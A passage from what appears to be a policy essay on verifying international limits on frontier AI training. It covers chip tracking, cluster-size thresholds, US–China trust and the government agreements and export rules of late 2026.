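Koopmanschap and Barten themselves reply that inspectors may need to search only once. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart also recommend, the hidden stock would stop growing after the agreement began. Such tracking is realistic while TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would still have to find the chips hidden before the agreement.

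AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident, arguing that inspectors could make secret training runs extremely difficult by working alongside data center staff, questioning them and examining the equipment. That may be true at declared sites, but inspectors can only do this at data centers they know about.

### Training spread over many small sites

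An operator could also leave the chips unhidden but spread a run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues aims to prevent this by requiring monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is low enough to cover ordinary consumer equipment. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so fewer than 50 would match the treaty's limit.

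Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out small-scale computing. They suggest that governments could set the threshold as high as hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers were already approaching that scale in early 2025. This would exempt small companies and owners of gaming computers, but would also leave small secret uses of a frontier model largely unchecked.

Harack and colleagues accept that inspectors may have to cover small data centers. Their pessimistic assumptions account for training spread across sites that inspectors know about, but inspectors would still have to find the sites they don't know about.

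### Would rival governments agree?

Other sceptics doubt that governments want an agreement. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President Vance saying he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might carry on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers binding agreements with serious enforcement unlikely for now, but thinks the US and China would both gain from sharing tests and safeguards.

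Wagman (2026) replies in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement requires only enough confidence on each side that the other is also restrained, not trust. This is a good answer to Vance's worry only if the verification works. Governments are unlikely to accept limits they cannot check, but they also have little reason to pay for verification unless they expect to accept the limits.

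Harack and colleagues want governments to break that circle by developing the methods first. They point out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Baker and colleagues add that a crisis can change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. If that happened with AI, having tested equipment ready would help.

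In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using talks with China to prepare verification measures.

Another doubt concerns enforcement inside China. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. In reply, the post notes that IAEA inspectors already work with Chinese nuclear agencies. This precedent is useful but limited. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states, including China, to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors visit only civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection.

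### What governments have agreed so far

None of the main government moves of late 2026 established a check on the workloads inside data centers.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an earlier proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the channel was announced, it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to report. The channel could be useful after an alarm, but it depends on one government choosing to tell the other.

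Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. Neither statement included a way to check workloads. Human control would be hard to verify from a data center's power or network records, because a model does the same calculations whether or not a person later reviews its advice.

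Britain wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could eventually extend to workloads, but so far Britain has proposed only broad principles.

A more concrete US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between checking where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. The licence requirement depends mainly on who uses the chips, so it can apply whether a Chinese customer is training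 a frontier model or running a translation service.

Baker and colleagues see a commercial reason to go further. If the United States could verify how foreign data centers used their chips, it could allow more chip sales for harmless work and still block the uses it fears.
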